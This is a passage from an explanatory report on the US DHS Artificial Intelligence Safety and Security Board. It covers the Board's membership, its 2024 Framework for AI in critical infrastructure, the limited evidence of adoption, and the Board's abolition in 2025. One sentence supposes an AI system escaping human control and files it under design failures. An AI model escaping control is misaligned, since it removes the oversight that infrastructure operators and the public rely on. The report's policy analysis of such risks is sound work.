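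The Board also lacked a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, the computers that open valves, switch circuits and run pumps. Biden had asked for advice on security and incident response, and an attack on these systems can cut off electricity or contaminate water. Members could ask their own staff for help, and Cisco and Microsoft both employ people who work on the subject, but nobody held a seat because of that expertise.

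None of the 22 members was a full-time researcher on catastrophic risk. Amodei came closest, since his company studies the dangers of its own models, but he sat on the Board as the company's chief executive. Mayorkas could have considered candidates from American universities, such as Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on both computer security and AI and had signed the statement on extinction risk.

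Labour unions had no seat either, although AI may change the jobs of people who run trains, power plants and ports. DHS published statements from 13 members when it announced the Board, and only Bastian, an employer, mentioned jobs. The Senate forum in September 2023 had included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, as well as Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

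Mayorkas explained why he excluded social media companies because a reporter asked. In coverage of the April announcement and the November briefing, he gave no public reason for the board's other omissions, so it is unclear whether he considered and rejected those people or never thought of them.

### Changes after April 2024

The membership was out of date within weeks. On 14 May, 18 days after the announcement, Amazon said that Selipsky would step down as head of Amazon Web Services and that Matt Garman, its head of sales and marketing, would succeed him (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon AWS CEO Adam Selipsky is out*). The handover was due in June (ITPro, *AWS CEO Adam Selipsky to step down in June*).

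It is not clear what happened to Selipsky's seat after he left Amazon. DHS's founding notice provided for replacing a vice chair who left early but set no rule for a member who changed jobs. Selipsky was a representative member, so it would have made little sense for him to stay. But Garman would not have inherited the seat automatically, because the Secretary had to appoint each member.

At the November briefing, Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported the Framework, according to Federal News Network. DHS had announced 22 members in April. Mayorkas may have added someone since then, or he may have been counting himself as chair. If he was counting himself, the figure would suggest that all 22 original seats were filled, including Amazon's. The Federal News Network report does not name a new member or explain the number.

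The public record also does not identify a vice chair. DHS did not name one when it announced the members, and Federal News Network, Government Technology and Defense One do not mention one in their reports on the November briefing.

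## What did the board produce?

The Board first met on 6 May 2024, and its one known product, the Framework, appeared six months later. Some of the Framework's ideas predate the Board. The members seem mainly to have added a division of labour among five groups, from cloud-computing companies to government agencies.

### The meetings

Mayorkas convened the Board ten days after he announced it. Most public information about the meeting comes from him, and he described it the next day at the RSA security conference in San Francisco. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, members discussed how AI affects the security of infrastructure, and several warned of the "potential perpetuation of implicit bias". They also began to plan defences against malicious uses and unintended effects of AI.

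The warning about bias applied to DHS's own work at least as much as to that of power or water companies. DHS already used AI in dozens of ways, including to manage claims for hurricane damage. Biden had asked for advice on AI in infrastructure, so with this warning the members had gone beyond that subject at their first meeting.

Two reports from November list three more problems that members had raised: the lack of a common approach to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and companies' reluctance to share information within their industries. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* dates the list to the May meeting. Miliard's *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere* gives no date. Neither report specifies the flaws in physical security.

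GovCIO reported that Mayorkas also came out of the meeting thinking a board with such members could help bring different countries' approaches to AI closer together. He spoke of working closely with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There is no public sign that the Board produced anything on this subject.

DHS had planned quarterly meetings, which would have put the second in about August and the third in about November. No public record of either has been found. This is weak evidence that they did not happen, because the exemption from FACA meant DHS did not have to announce meetings or publish minutes. The members must have exchanged views after May, since DHS later described the Framework as the result of "considerable dialogue and debate" among them. They could have done so in full meetings, in calls between their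 staff or in written comments on a draft. It is also unclear which chief executives attended in person and whether anyone objected to parts of the text.

DHS initially gave the Board two tasks, according to the announcement that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted. It was to recommend ways to adopt AI safely in essential services, and to serve as a forum where DHS, infrastructure companies and AI leaders could share information about security risks. The Framework fulfils the first task. Outsiders cannot judge whether the forum worked, because companies would have shared such information in confidence. Members may also have given Mayorkas private advice on other matters.

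### DHS papers the Board did not write

DHS issued two other AI documents in the same spring, under the same executive order, and they are easy to mistake for the Board's work. One was a set of safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, and the other was a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DHS (2024) announced both on 29 April 2024, before the Board had met, in a press release that also praised the new Board.

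CISA led the work on the guidelines, *Mitigating AI Risk*, which cover only the companies and agencies that own or run infrastructure. They build on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, published in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, one of the guidelines' suggestions is to create a culture of risk management that prioritises safety and security outcomes.

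DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office prepared the weapons report. The office finished the 24-page report in late April, but DHS did not publish it until 21 June, MeriTalk reported. Private AI laboratories were among the outside contributors, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). Those laboratories may have included companies whose heads sat on the Board, but if so, they contributed separately from the Board.

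The Framework also borrows from earlier DHS work. Its three categories of vulnerability come from guidance that CISA issued in December 2023, four months before the Board existed, as GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) shows. Miliard is therefore wrong to credit the Board with helping to identify them.

### How the Framework came about

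In announcing the Framework, DHS said the idea came from the Board, whose members had seen a need for clear guidance on what each layer of the AI supply chain should do (Security Today, *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*). A utility that buys an AI tool depends on the company that built it, which depends on the company that rents out the servers, but the April guidelines addressed only the utility.

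The document was legally DHS's, but accounts of who wrote it differ. The law firm Akin (2024) names the Board as joint publisher in *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. Boak (2024) writes in *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure* that DHS developed it in consultation with the Board. DHS went furthest, claiming that the groups to which the recommendations apply had developed them.

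It is unknown how much of the text came from the members. Mayorkas told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" and had helped to keep the guidelines practical, according to Federal News Network. That could mean that executives pointed out advice that engineers could not follow, or that they talked DHS out of advice they disliked.

The Framework takes up the problems that members raised in May. It gives companies, which had lacked a common approach, a shared list of tasks. It also covers the physical protection of data centres and encourages infrastructure operators to share information on how their AI systems perform. This last remedy is the least convincing, because a voluntary recommendation does not reduce the fear of lawsuits or embarrassment that can keep a company quiet about faults.

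Mayorkas called the document "descriptive and not prescriptive". Defense One quotes him arguing that AI was changing too quickly for detailed instructions, and he wanted DHS to revise the text as the industry developed. The Framework itself uses similarly mild wording, proposing actions that organisations "can consider, adapt, and implement" (quoted in Livesay, 2024, *DHS releases AI safety framework focused on critical infrastructure*).

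The Framework was still more specific than what came before. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* reports that DHS meant it to follow earlier Biden initiatives, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (a non-binding statement of principles) and the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Mayorkas said the Framework was far more detailed than those commitments. The law firm Morrison Foerster made a similar comparison with the NIST guide, which helps any organisation think about AI risk in general, whereas the Framework names the kinds of organisation involved and makes separate recommendations for each.

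### Three kinds of vulnerability and four levels of risk

The Framework starts from three ways AI can endanger infrastructure. The April guidelines use much the same categories. GAO gives CISA's definitions, and Hogan Lovells lists examples from the guidelines.

- **Attacks using AI.** Someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or a cyberattack. An attacker might have a model write convincing emails that trick control-room staff into giving away passwords.
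- **Attacks on AI systems.** Someone interferes with an AI system that supports infrastructure. The attacker might tamper with its data so that it makes harmful decisions, stop it from working, or copy the model.
- **Failures of design and implementation.** Nobody attacks, but poor planning, construction or upkeep makes the system malfunction. Examples include staff who trust a tool too much or too little, statistical bias, and "brittleness", when a system works in familiar conditions and breaks down in new ones.

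An AI system that escaped human control would fit best in the third category, since CISA's definition covers "unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure". But the examples are ordinary engineering faults, so a reader at a utility would probably not think of a system escaping control.

DHS and the Board then sorted the possible harms into four levels by scale, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. At the lowest level, a flawed system damages or disrupts one facility and the local population loses a service. The second level covers harm to a whole sector, such as failures of AI systems at energy or water utilities, interruptions to medical or financial services, or AI-assisted interference with elections. The third covers harms that spread between sectors, such as a cyberattack on information technology that could cut off many other services, or a logistics failure that could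 break supply chains. It also covers environmental damage from the growth of AI.

The highest level, "nationally significant" risk, covers both AI that has a widespread effect on people's safety or rights and AI that significantly helps someone develop, make or use conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ranking was meant to help organisations set priorities, but Baker McKenzie does not describe any recommendation that applies only at a particular level.

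### The recommendations

DHS grouped its recommendations into five areas of responsibility: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely and securely, and monitoring its performance and impact. "Environments" here means the computers, networks and buildings where people develop and run AI.

The table condenses Baker McKenzie's breakdown for the three roles that companies mostly fill. The item on dangerous capabilities comes from DHS's announcement.

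| Area | Cloud and compute providers | AI developers | Infrastructure owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environments | Vet suppliers; control access; protect data centres | Control access to models and data; plan for incidents | Secure existing IT systems |
| Responsible design | Report vulnerabilities | Build in security from the start; test for dangerous capabilities; check alignment with human-centric values | Buy AI responsibly; assess the risks of each use; add safety mechanisms and human oversight |
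| Data governance | Keep data confidential and available | Respect privacy and individual choice; check the quality of data and outputs | Protect customer data used to adapt models; manage what data they collect |
| Safe deployment | Test systems | Match access to risk; identify AI-generated content; be open with customers and the public | Keep up basic cybersecurity; train staff; be open with consumers |
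| Monitoring | Watch for unusual activity; prepare for incidents; offer clear ways to report harm | Watch for unusual or hostile use; disclose and fix risks; support independent assessments | Include AI in incident plans; share performance data; retest systems; keep backups |

**Cloud and compute providers** rent out the computing power that others use to build and run AI. Much of their list is standard security practice, but some of it concerns their customers' customers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that providers should work out backup plans with clients that run critical services, and should scan their systems for threats, including those that stem from AI, or let clients do so. They should report suspicious activity through existing channels where possible, such as the information-sharing centres that companies in an industry use to warn one another.

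**AI developers** have the most technical list. DHS defined the term broadly, to include anyone who gives others access to AI models or applications, so a software firm that builds a grid-management tool on another company's model is also a developer. According to Alston & Bird's summary, developers should test whether a system stays reliable in a wide range of conditions beyond the normal ones, and should give infrastructure customers what they need to assess the risks. Some items are conditional. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, developers should identify AI-generated content only where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable", which leaves the company to judge what is reasonable.

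**Infrastructure owners and operators** decide where AI may influence a pump, a switch or a payment. DHS wanted them to involve people appropriately in consequential decisions that could harm infrastructure, and to have top executives take part in the key choices. It also wanted operators to share their results with AI developers and researchers, because only operators see how a model behaves outside the laboratory, such as during a storm.

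**Civil society**, as the Framework defines it, includes non-profits, universities and labour unions. These groups should:

- help government and industry to write standards that companies can readily adopt;
- study how to evaluate AI in infrastructure, including through red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers;
- educate policymakers and the public;
- propose values and safeguards to guide the development and use of AI.

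Most of them could do only part of this without help, because a university cannot examine a utility's AI system unless the utility allows it.

**The public sector** both uses AI and oversees others who do. As users, agencies should improve services with AI, keep it from conflicting with core government functions and avoid discriminatory results. As overseers, they should raise standards through law and regulation, fund basic research on safety and cooperate with other countries. Federal News Network quotes passages that are unusually direct for this document, including "Public sector entities should not fund discriminatory technologies."

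### An illustration: a power company and a heatwave

The following invented example shows how the recommendations would fit together at a power company that uses an AI model to balance load, which means keeping electricity supply equal to demand from moment to moment. The setting is realistic, since DHS named preventing blackouts as an existing use of AI. The stakes are also higher than in many other uses. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that a failed model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can cut off power.

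The company's model forecasts demand in each district and recommends which generators to run. A software firm developed it, the company adapted it with readings from customers' electricity meters, and it runs on rented cloud servers. A record heatwave brings temperatures that were absent from the model's training data. The model forecasts too little demand, so the company keeps too few generators running, and part of a city loses power for six hours. Under the Framework, this is a failure of design and implementation, and probably a risk at the lowest of the four levels.

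#### Before the fault

The developer should have tested the model in both normal and extreme weather, and told the power company under what conditions the forecasts become unreliable. The cloud provider should have vetted its equipment, tested its systems and agreed a backup plan, so that the forecasts continue if one data centre fails.

The power company has the most to do. It should have compared the risks of letting the model control generators directly with those of letting it only make recommendations, and given an engineer the authority to overrule the model. It should also have trained that engineer, kept a backup forecasting method and told customers that it uses AI. Meter readings can reveal when people are at home, so the company should have protected that data when it adapted the model.

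In civil society, university researchers could have helped design tests for such models, and a consumer group could have argued for safeguards to stop the system from repeatedly cutting off the same poor districts first. In the public sector, a regulator should have developed standards and oversight for AI on the grid, and the city should have prepared its emergency services for a blackout.

#### After the fault

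The power company's engineers should switch to the reserve method and follow an incident plan that covers AI failures. Once power is restored, the company should test the model again and share the results with the developer and researchers. The cloud provider should check for unusual activity, because an attack could produce the same symptoms as a bad forecast, and report anything suspicious.

The developer should find the cause, correct it and warn other customers. Researchers could use the shared data to improve their tests. Consumer groups could explain the failure to the public and check whether some neighbourhoods waited longer for power than others. The city should look after residents who depend on electrical medical equipment. The regulator could then decide whether the incident calls for stricter standards.

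Nearly all the later steps depend on whether the power company is willing to share what it knows. If its lawyers advise against it, the developer may never learn why the forecast failed, and a second utility using the same model could have a similar blackout in the next heatwave. The Framework encourages the company to share its data but cannot force it to.

### Catastrophic risk and civil rights in the text

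Three recommendations to AI developers reflect concerns about catastrophic risk, most clearly the advice to test for dangerous capabilities. Alston & Bird describe it as a strategy to identify abilities related to "autonomous activity, physical and life sciences, cybersecurity", and others that could affect infrastructure in high-risk settings. A model with such abilities might act for long periods without supervision, help someone make a pathogen, or break into a control system.

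These subjects resemble the dangers in Biden's definition of "dual-use foundation models" in Executive Order 14110. OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own policies for similar tests by the end of 2023. The recommendation could therefore have come from the order, the two companies or DHS staff. It contained little that was new for the developers on the Board and was more useful for setting an expectation for others. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, Amodei welcomed the emphasis on evaluating models' capabilities, security testing and secure internal systems.

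The advice to align models with "human-centric values" is harder to classify. Researchers who worry about catastrophe use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it becomes very capable. According to Alston & Bird's summary, models should reflect human values and goals so that they are helpful, accurate, unbiased and transparent. A developer could satisfy much of that by making a chatbot more polite and less prejudiced, without researching whether a more powerful system would stay under control.

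DHS also encouraged developers to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure and its consumers. These would address a basic weakness of safety testing, that companies have a commercial interest in passing their own tests. Outside assessors could look for both dangerous capabilities and discrimination, so people concerned about either had reason to want them.

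Civil rights concerns appear in the recommendations to more of the groups:

- Developers should test for bias and respect people's legal rights, stated choices and reasonable expectations of privacy.
- Infrastructure operators should protect customers' data and tell the public when they use AI to provide a service.
- Civil society should propose safeguards for privacy, civil rights and human rights.
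- Public agencies should avoid discriminatory uses of AI and make sure that private companies protect the rights of individuals and communities.

The recommendations on catastrophic risk, by contrast, apply almost entirely to developers. This is partly because only a developer can test a model before release, whereas a bank, a hospital or a city government can discriminate with a model that somebody else built. The pattern also fits the discussion of bias in May, but the Board cannot take all the credit, because the April guidelines had already listed statistical bias among design failures.

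### What the Framework left out

The Framework was voluntary advice, so it contained no penalties for companies that ignored it. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets legal requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, AI systems for critical infrastructure can count as high-risk under the Act, and suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight before selling them. DHS recommended several similar practices in the Framework.

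Although the Framework is voluntary, DHS could have included thresholds and deadlines in it. For example, it could have described how much help with a cyberattack a model must give before its developer should restrict access, or suggested that developers warn other customers within three days of finding a serious fault. DHS's announcement and the law firms' analyses contain no such numbers or dates. They also give no test for when a model presents the "heightened risks" that call for an independent assessment, so in practice its developer would decide. According to Morrison Foerster, the Framework cites more detailed technical documents for many of its recommendations. These may help an engineer who wants to comply, but they don't commit developers to following the advice.

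DHS also did not adapt the recommendations to each of the 16 sectors, so a large bank and a small water company received the same list. Mayorkas acknowledged in his cover letter that further work was needed. Baker McKenzie reported that he planned to consult infrastructure organisations on how to fit the Framework to particular sectors.

Mayorkas told reporters that wide adoption of the non-binding Framework could "ward off precipitous regulation" that failed to keep pace with business. Yet the Framework encourages governments to advance AI safety through statutes and regulation. The two positions are compatible if he objected only to hasty rules, but he did not explain how long governments should wait or how many companies would have to follow the Framework before rules became unnecessary.

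## Did anyone adopt the board's framework?

There is no clear public evidence that any organisation changed its practices because of the Framework, though some companies may have used it without saying so. Board members praised it, law firms recommended it to clients, and an industry body passed it on to water companies. DHS published it nine days after Donald Trump won the 2024 election and 67 days before he took office, which left Mayorkas little time to promote it.

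### How voluntary advice can change behaviour

DHS had no power to make anyone follow the Framework, but voluntary advice can still take effect in several ways:

- Board members could apply it in their own organisations. The head of Delta, for example, could have told his staff to check every AI system the airline bought against the list for infrastructure operators.
- Buyers could write it into contracts. A power company might refuse to buy forecasting software unless the developer promised to test it for extreme weather. The developer would then have a legal duty to its customer, though it had none to DHS.
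- Regulators and courts could treat it as a description of reasonable care. If a town sued a water company over an AI failure, its lawyers could argue that a careful company would have kept a backup system, as DHS had advised.
- Officials could copy it into later guidance, so that the advice reached companies that had never read the original.

Board members could have started using the framework immediately. It would take longer to appear in contracts, lawsuits and new guidance, so a lack of examples in early 2025 would be very weak evidence that no one had adopted it. A lack of examples by late 2026 is somewhat stronger evidence.

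### What Mayorkas expected

Mayorkas relied mainly on the board's members to implement the guidelines and "catalyze other organizations in their respective spheres" to do the same, Government Technology reported from the November briefing. According to FedScoop, he said the members had already embraced the guidelines and that he had talked to individual companies and organisations about their work towards implementing them. FedScoop's report does not name any of them or describe any changes they had made. In a written statement quoted by MeriTalk, he urged "every executive, developer, and elected official" to adopt the Framework.

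This plan suited the technology companies better than the infrastructure operators. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services each serve many businesses, so a change in how they vetted suppliers or reported suspicious activity would have affected customers who had never heard of the Board. Delta could set an example for other airlines, but most sectors had no Board member who could do the same.

Mayorkas also hoped for adoption "across the Atlantic". In his cover letter, he promised talks with other countries on a common approach to AI in infrastructure, according to *Setting the Standard*, which the law firm Baker McKenzie published a week after the Framework.

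The election made all of this doubtful. Trump had promised to repeal the executive order behind the Board, and his transition team had not yet arrived at DHS when Mayorkas spoke. When asked whether the Framework might change under Trump, Mayorkas said policy would be the president-elect's "prerogative", Boak reported. According to Federal News Network, Mayorkas hoped the Board would continue and predicted that the Framework "will endure" in any case.

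He had some grounds for this prediction, because companies could follow the advice whether or not the Board survived. But 67 days is a short time for a large company to rewrite its purchasing rules or retrain control-room staff, and executives had less reason to please a secretary who was about to leave. DHS had announced quarterly meetings, which would have put the next one after November in about February 2025. The members lost their seats before then, so they never had a scheduled meeting where they could tell one another what they had done.

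### An alternative to regulation

Mayorkas hoped wide adoption would hold off premature regulation, which he feared could "impair our leadership in the world and suffocate our inventiveness", as quoted by Government Technology. The news article *DHS Releases AI Plan But Will It Stand* adds that he meant legislation as well as agency rules.

This can be a sensible position on timing. DHS stated in the Framework that "no comprehensive regulation currently exists" for AI in infrastructure, so the immediate alternative to voluntary advice was often no advice. Congress can take years to amend a law, whereas DHS could revise the Framework, which Mayorkas called a "living document", whenever the technology changed. Companies could also find out which practices worked before legislators made any of them compulsory. Stone (2024), an IBM sales representative, expected something like this, writing in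 *DHS: Guidance for AI in Critical Infrastructure* on the company's website that the Framework could be "the catalyst" for a comprehensive set of regulatory measures.

A sceptic would point out that companies that stood to gain from a delay in legislation had helped to write the voluntary substitute. They would have to pay to comply with new rules, but would face no penalties for ignoring the framework while legislators waited. The largest developers already did some of what DHS recommended, and adopting the rest might have cost them little compared with complying with a strict law.

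The sceptical view fits the civil society members less well. Mayorkas said that every member supported the Framework, which would include the civil rights leaders, who had no commercial reason to avoid regulation. They may have accepted voluntary advice because it was the most they could get in 2024.

Voluntary guidelines can reasonably take the place of a law for a time if somebody checks whether companies follow them. Neither DHS's announcement nor the law firms' analyses mention a plan to count adopters or a date for judging the results. Without these, Congress could not have told whether the voluntary scheme was succeeding or companies were ignoring it. The sceptics are therefore right about the likely effect, even if Mayorkas's motives were good.

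The federal government kept using voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to develop one that lets companies give the government early access to advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Framework deserves little credit for this, since people already expected Trump to favour deregulation when DHS published it.

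### Praise from members and officials

The warmest comments came from people with a stake in the framework. Kirkland (2024), in *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure*, reports that IBM's Krishna called it a "powerful tool" and said his company was proud to have supported its development.

Amodei was more measured. In the statement Biometric Update quotes, he said the Framework "correctly identifies" that AI may bring opportunities and challenges for infrastructure. He called the practices it recommended to developers "key areas for continued analysis and discussion", but he did not promise his company would do anything new.

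Marc Benioff, head of the business software company Salesforce, said the Framework "promotes collaboration" among the groups involved. He was not one of the board's original 22 members. He may have been the unexplained 23rd member, which would mean he was praising his own board's work, but Kirkland does not say.

Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said the Framework would "complement the work we're doing at the Department of Commerce". Her department's AI Safety Institute was writing its own guidance on accidents and the misuse of AI models. Her support suggests that the two departments did not see their efforts as competing, but she served in the same cabinet as Mayorkas and was unlikely to criticise his work in public.

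### Outside assessments

The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the Framework was likely to influence industry standards. It also thought the Framework was more likely than the Board to survive the change of president, because industry had helped write it. The firm encouraged companies to compare the recommendations with their existing processes for managing AI risk and to consider adding whatever was missing. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, wrote in January 2025 that the recommendations "may become industry standard", either through further government action or because companies adopted them voluntarily.

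These lawyers had no part in the Board, but they earn money by helping companies comply with such documents, so they had a reason to present this one as important. They also made their predictions within two months of the framework's publication, before anyone could have seen results.

Security specialists were milder. David Brauchler, a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, said in *DHS Releases AI Plan But Will It Stand* that the document acknowledged that long-standing principles of software security and privacy also apply to AI, and that it recognised new risks from automation. His comments were approving, but they also imply that much of the advice was familiar.

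Silva (2024), in *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure*, a summary for the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu, found the advice broadly applicable to industrial control systems but thought most organisations would have to tailor it to their own equipment. He also compared it with earlier frameworks from NIST, which many organisations have used to write their security policies. Similar use would have been a success for the Framework, but NIST is a permanent agency that can keep revising and promoting its guides, while the Framework's sponsors were gone within ten weeks.

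### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Searches of the web and academic preprints for the Framework's name found only a few later uses. Single queries about two CISA guides and about NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, added little. The searches did not cover state rules, contracts, court records, regulators' files, government audits or companies' own policies. These include several of the places where the Framework was most likely to have had an effect, and some, such as contracts and internal policies, are usually confidential.

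The clearest trace of the Framework among members' companies is Stone's article, which IBM published at the end of December 2024. He recommends the Framework to readers but does not describe any change in how IBM develops or sells AI.

There is even less evidence that the Framework affected contracts. Kirkland wrote on 19 November 2024 that leaders of companies that sell to the government were "paying attention" to the Framework so they could stay trusted partners. She did not name any company that had changed its products or any agency that had required vendors to follow the Framework.

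The Framework reached some of the operators it was meant for. On the same day, WaterISAC, through which American water companies share security warnings, told its members about it. *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (Zupan, 2024) encouraged any member using or considering AI to review the document. This is a modest example of the spread Mayorkas wanted, in a sector that had no leader on the Board. It is unknown how many water companies read the Framework or acted on it.

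On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment plants. Like DHS a year earlier, the agencies advised infrastructure operators to judge each use of AI on its merits, test systems, maintain human oversight and include AI in their incident plans.

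The agencies were more specific about what can go wrong in a control room. A model can lose accuracy as conditions move away from its training data, false alarms can distract operators, and staff who rely on AI can forget how to run equipment by hand. They wrote only for owners and operators, not for all five groups in the Framework. They also defined "safety" strictly as physical safety, and none of their four main principles concerns discrimination or civil rights.

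The overlap is not enough to show that the agencies borrowed from the Framework. CISA's guidelines of April 2024 predate the Board's first meeting, so CISA could have given the same advice without the Board.

CISA lists the Framework on its website under *Partner AI Publications*. But the undated list also includes Biden's revoked executive order, so CISA may not have updated it since the change of administration. TrustThink's private catalogue of AI guidance added the document on 30 October 2025 (*Roles and Responsibilities Framework for AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2025). The entry gives the version as 2024 and the status as final, although Mayorkas had hoped the Framework would be a living document.

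The searches found only one academic citation of the Framework. *SoK* (August 2026), a paper on how the most advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, lists it in its references alongside two NIST frameworks. Researchers evidently still knew of the Framework, but the citation doesn't show that any utility follows it.

At least one writer has exaggerated the Framework's force. Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure*, an undated newsletter item for developers of AI agents, states that governance in this field is "no longer purely advisory" because DHS has defined roles for operators, but defining those roles does not oblige companies to fill them. The item more plausibly predicts that security chiefs, regulators and auditors will increasingly judge AI products against such documents, though it gives no example of anyone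 doing so.

### Old habits and new ones

A company could follow most of the Framework without having been influenced by it. Alston & Bird noted that some of the recommended practices, such as keeping an incident response plan, vetting suppliers and making networks harder to break into, are often considered part of any reasonable security programme. A cloud company that vetted a chip supplier in 2025 would probably have done so without the Framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have tested for dangerous capabilities without it too.

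This also limits what the Framework could add in court. Lawyers suing a utility that had no incident plan could cite the Framework, but they could also cite older and better-known guidance.

Any effect of the Framework would be easier to detect in its less routine recommendations, such as the one that operators share data on how their AI systems perform. Suppose that in 2025 a power company began sending its software developer monthly figures on forecasting errors. The Framework would be a plausible cause if the company had never shared such figures before and its managers cited DHS's advice when they started. If they didn't cite it, the cause could just as easily be a costly forecasting mistake, an insurer's demand or a request from the developer.

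## How did the board end, and what took over its work?

Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the Board's members on 20 January 2025, along with the members of every other DHS advisory committee, and DHS abolished the empty Board effective 7 March. No single body took over all of its work. Infrastructure companies regained a private forum with the government in July 2026, and a new federal clearinghouse began to collect reports of software flaws, but neither is a standing board of outsiders on AI in infrastructure.

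### Three decisions by three people

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Effect on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 revokes Executive Order 14110 | President Trump | Ends the president's instruction to have a Board |
| 20 January 2025 | A memo ends all memberships of DHS advisory committees | Acting Secretary Huffman | Removes the members |
| 7 March 2025 | A notice under Executive Order 14217 ends eight DHS bodies | Secretary Kristi Noem | Abolishes the Board |

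In Executive Order 14148, Trump revoked more than 60 of Biden's orders, including the one on AI. That removed the president's instruction to set up the Board but left in place its second legal basis, section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which DHS had also cited in the founding notice.

DHS evidently thought the Board had survived the revocation of Biden's order in January, because it abolished the Board by name in March. A lawyer could still argue that the Board ended with the order, since Mayorkas had set it up "pursuant to" that order.

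In his memo, Huffman ordered "the termination of all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS", according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’*, but he did not abolish the committees themselves. He wrote about "future committee activities" and told the outgoing members that they were "welcome to reapply", so he expected at least some of the committees to continue.

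For the next 46 days the Board existed without outside members. The secretary was still its chair, so Noem, whom the Senate had confirmed by 29 January, was its only member. She could have appointed new members without asking the president or Congress.

Trump signed Executive Order 14217 on 19 February. Its stated aim was to "dramatically reduce the size of the Federal Government" (White House, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, 2025). He gave his aides 30 days to list further committees he could close as unnecessary (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). DHS closed its eight bodies after only 16 days and published the notice six days after the closures took effect.

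DHS cited section 871 and FACA as its authority for the closures. FACA did not apply to the Board, because Mayorkas had exempted it at the start. Nor did it apply to another of the eight bodies, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which successive secretaries had also exempted, according to a notice on the eRulemaking Program's site. The mistake probably made no legal difference, because section 871 was enough on its own. DHS seems to have written one paragraph to cover eight bodies with different legal positions.

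### The reasons DHS gave

None of the known reasons is specific to the Board. Huffman attributed the dismissals to DHS's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. In the March notice, DHS said only that closing the eight bodies was in its best interest.

DHS gave a slightly fuller explanation when reporters asked about CIPAC, calling that council "one of eight federal advisory committees which has fulfilled its purpose" (Friedman, 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*). This description is hard to apply to the AI board. The Board had finished one document, but Mayorkas had wanted to keep revising it, and the members had more than a year left in their two-year terms when Huffman dismissed them.

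### Objections, and the loss of the CSRB

Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, wrote to Noem on 29 January. He accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but called Huffman's decision to dismiss everyone without having qualified replacements ready "brash and shortsighted". He asked Noem to reinstate the members or quickly appoint others, and argued that the vacancies would help China, Russia and Iran.

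Peters described the work of several committees in detail, including groups on Great Lakes shipping, school safety and aviation security. The AI board appears only in a table of "active" committees at the end. The table gives the board's legal basis as Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked nine days earlier, and does not mention section 871.

The Trump administration's dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) drew the most attention. It stopped the CSRB's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American and foreign telephone companies. Defense One reported that the intruders had also targeted the communications of people connected to Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

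Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had left the CSRB the previous spring, expected that new members would have to start from scratch. She said the interview notes would survive, but "you had to actually be present" to understand them fully. Another member, whom Huffman had just dismissed, said the review was at an early stage and that the CSRB had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. Both spoke to Axios for *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*.

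That article names the AI board alongside the CSRB but does not mention any work that the AI board's dismissal interrupted. There may have been none, since the Framework had already been published and no public record shows that the Board had started anything else. The exemption from FACA may also have left the Board with fewer defenders, because outsiders could hardly protest the loss of work they had never been able to see.

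Republicans defended the dismissals as normal. Mark Green, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said Trump was "assembling his team" and that the new leaders should decide the CSRB's future, which might mean new members, a different structure or another way of examining intrusions. Brian Harrell, who had worked on cybersecurity at DHS in Trump's first term, told Defense One that such changes were "common with any new administration".

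This defence works better for the AI board than for the CSRB. An incoming secretary can reasonably want different policy advisers, but an inquiry into a foreign intrusion loses time and knowledge when all its investigators leave. However, Green was defending a pause before new appointments, and the AI board never got new members.

### Was the Board singled out?

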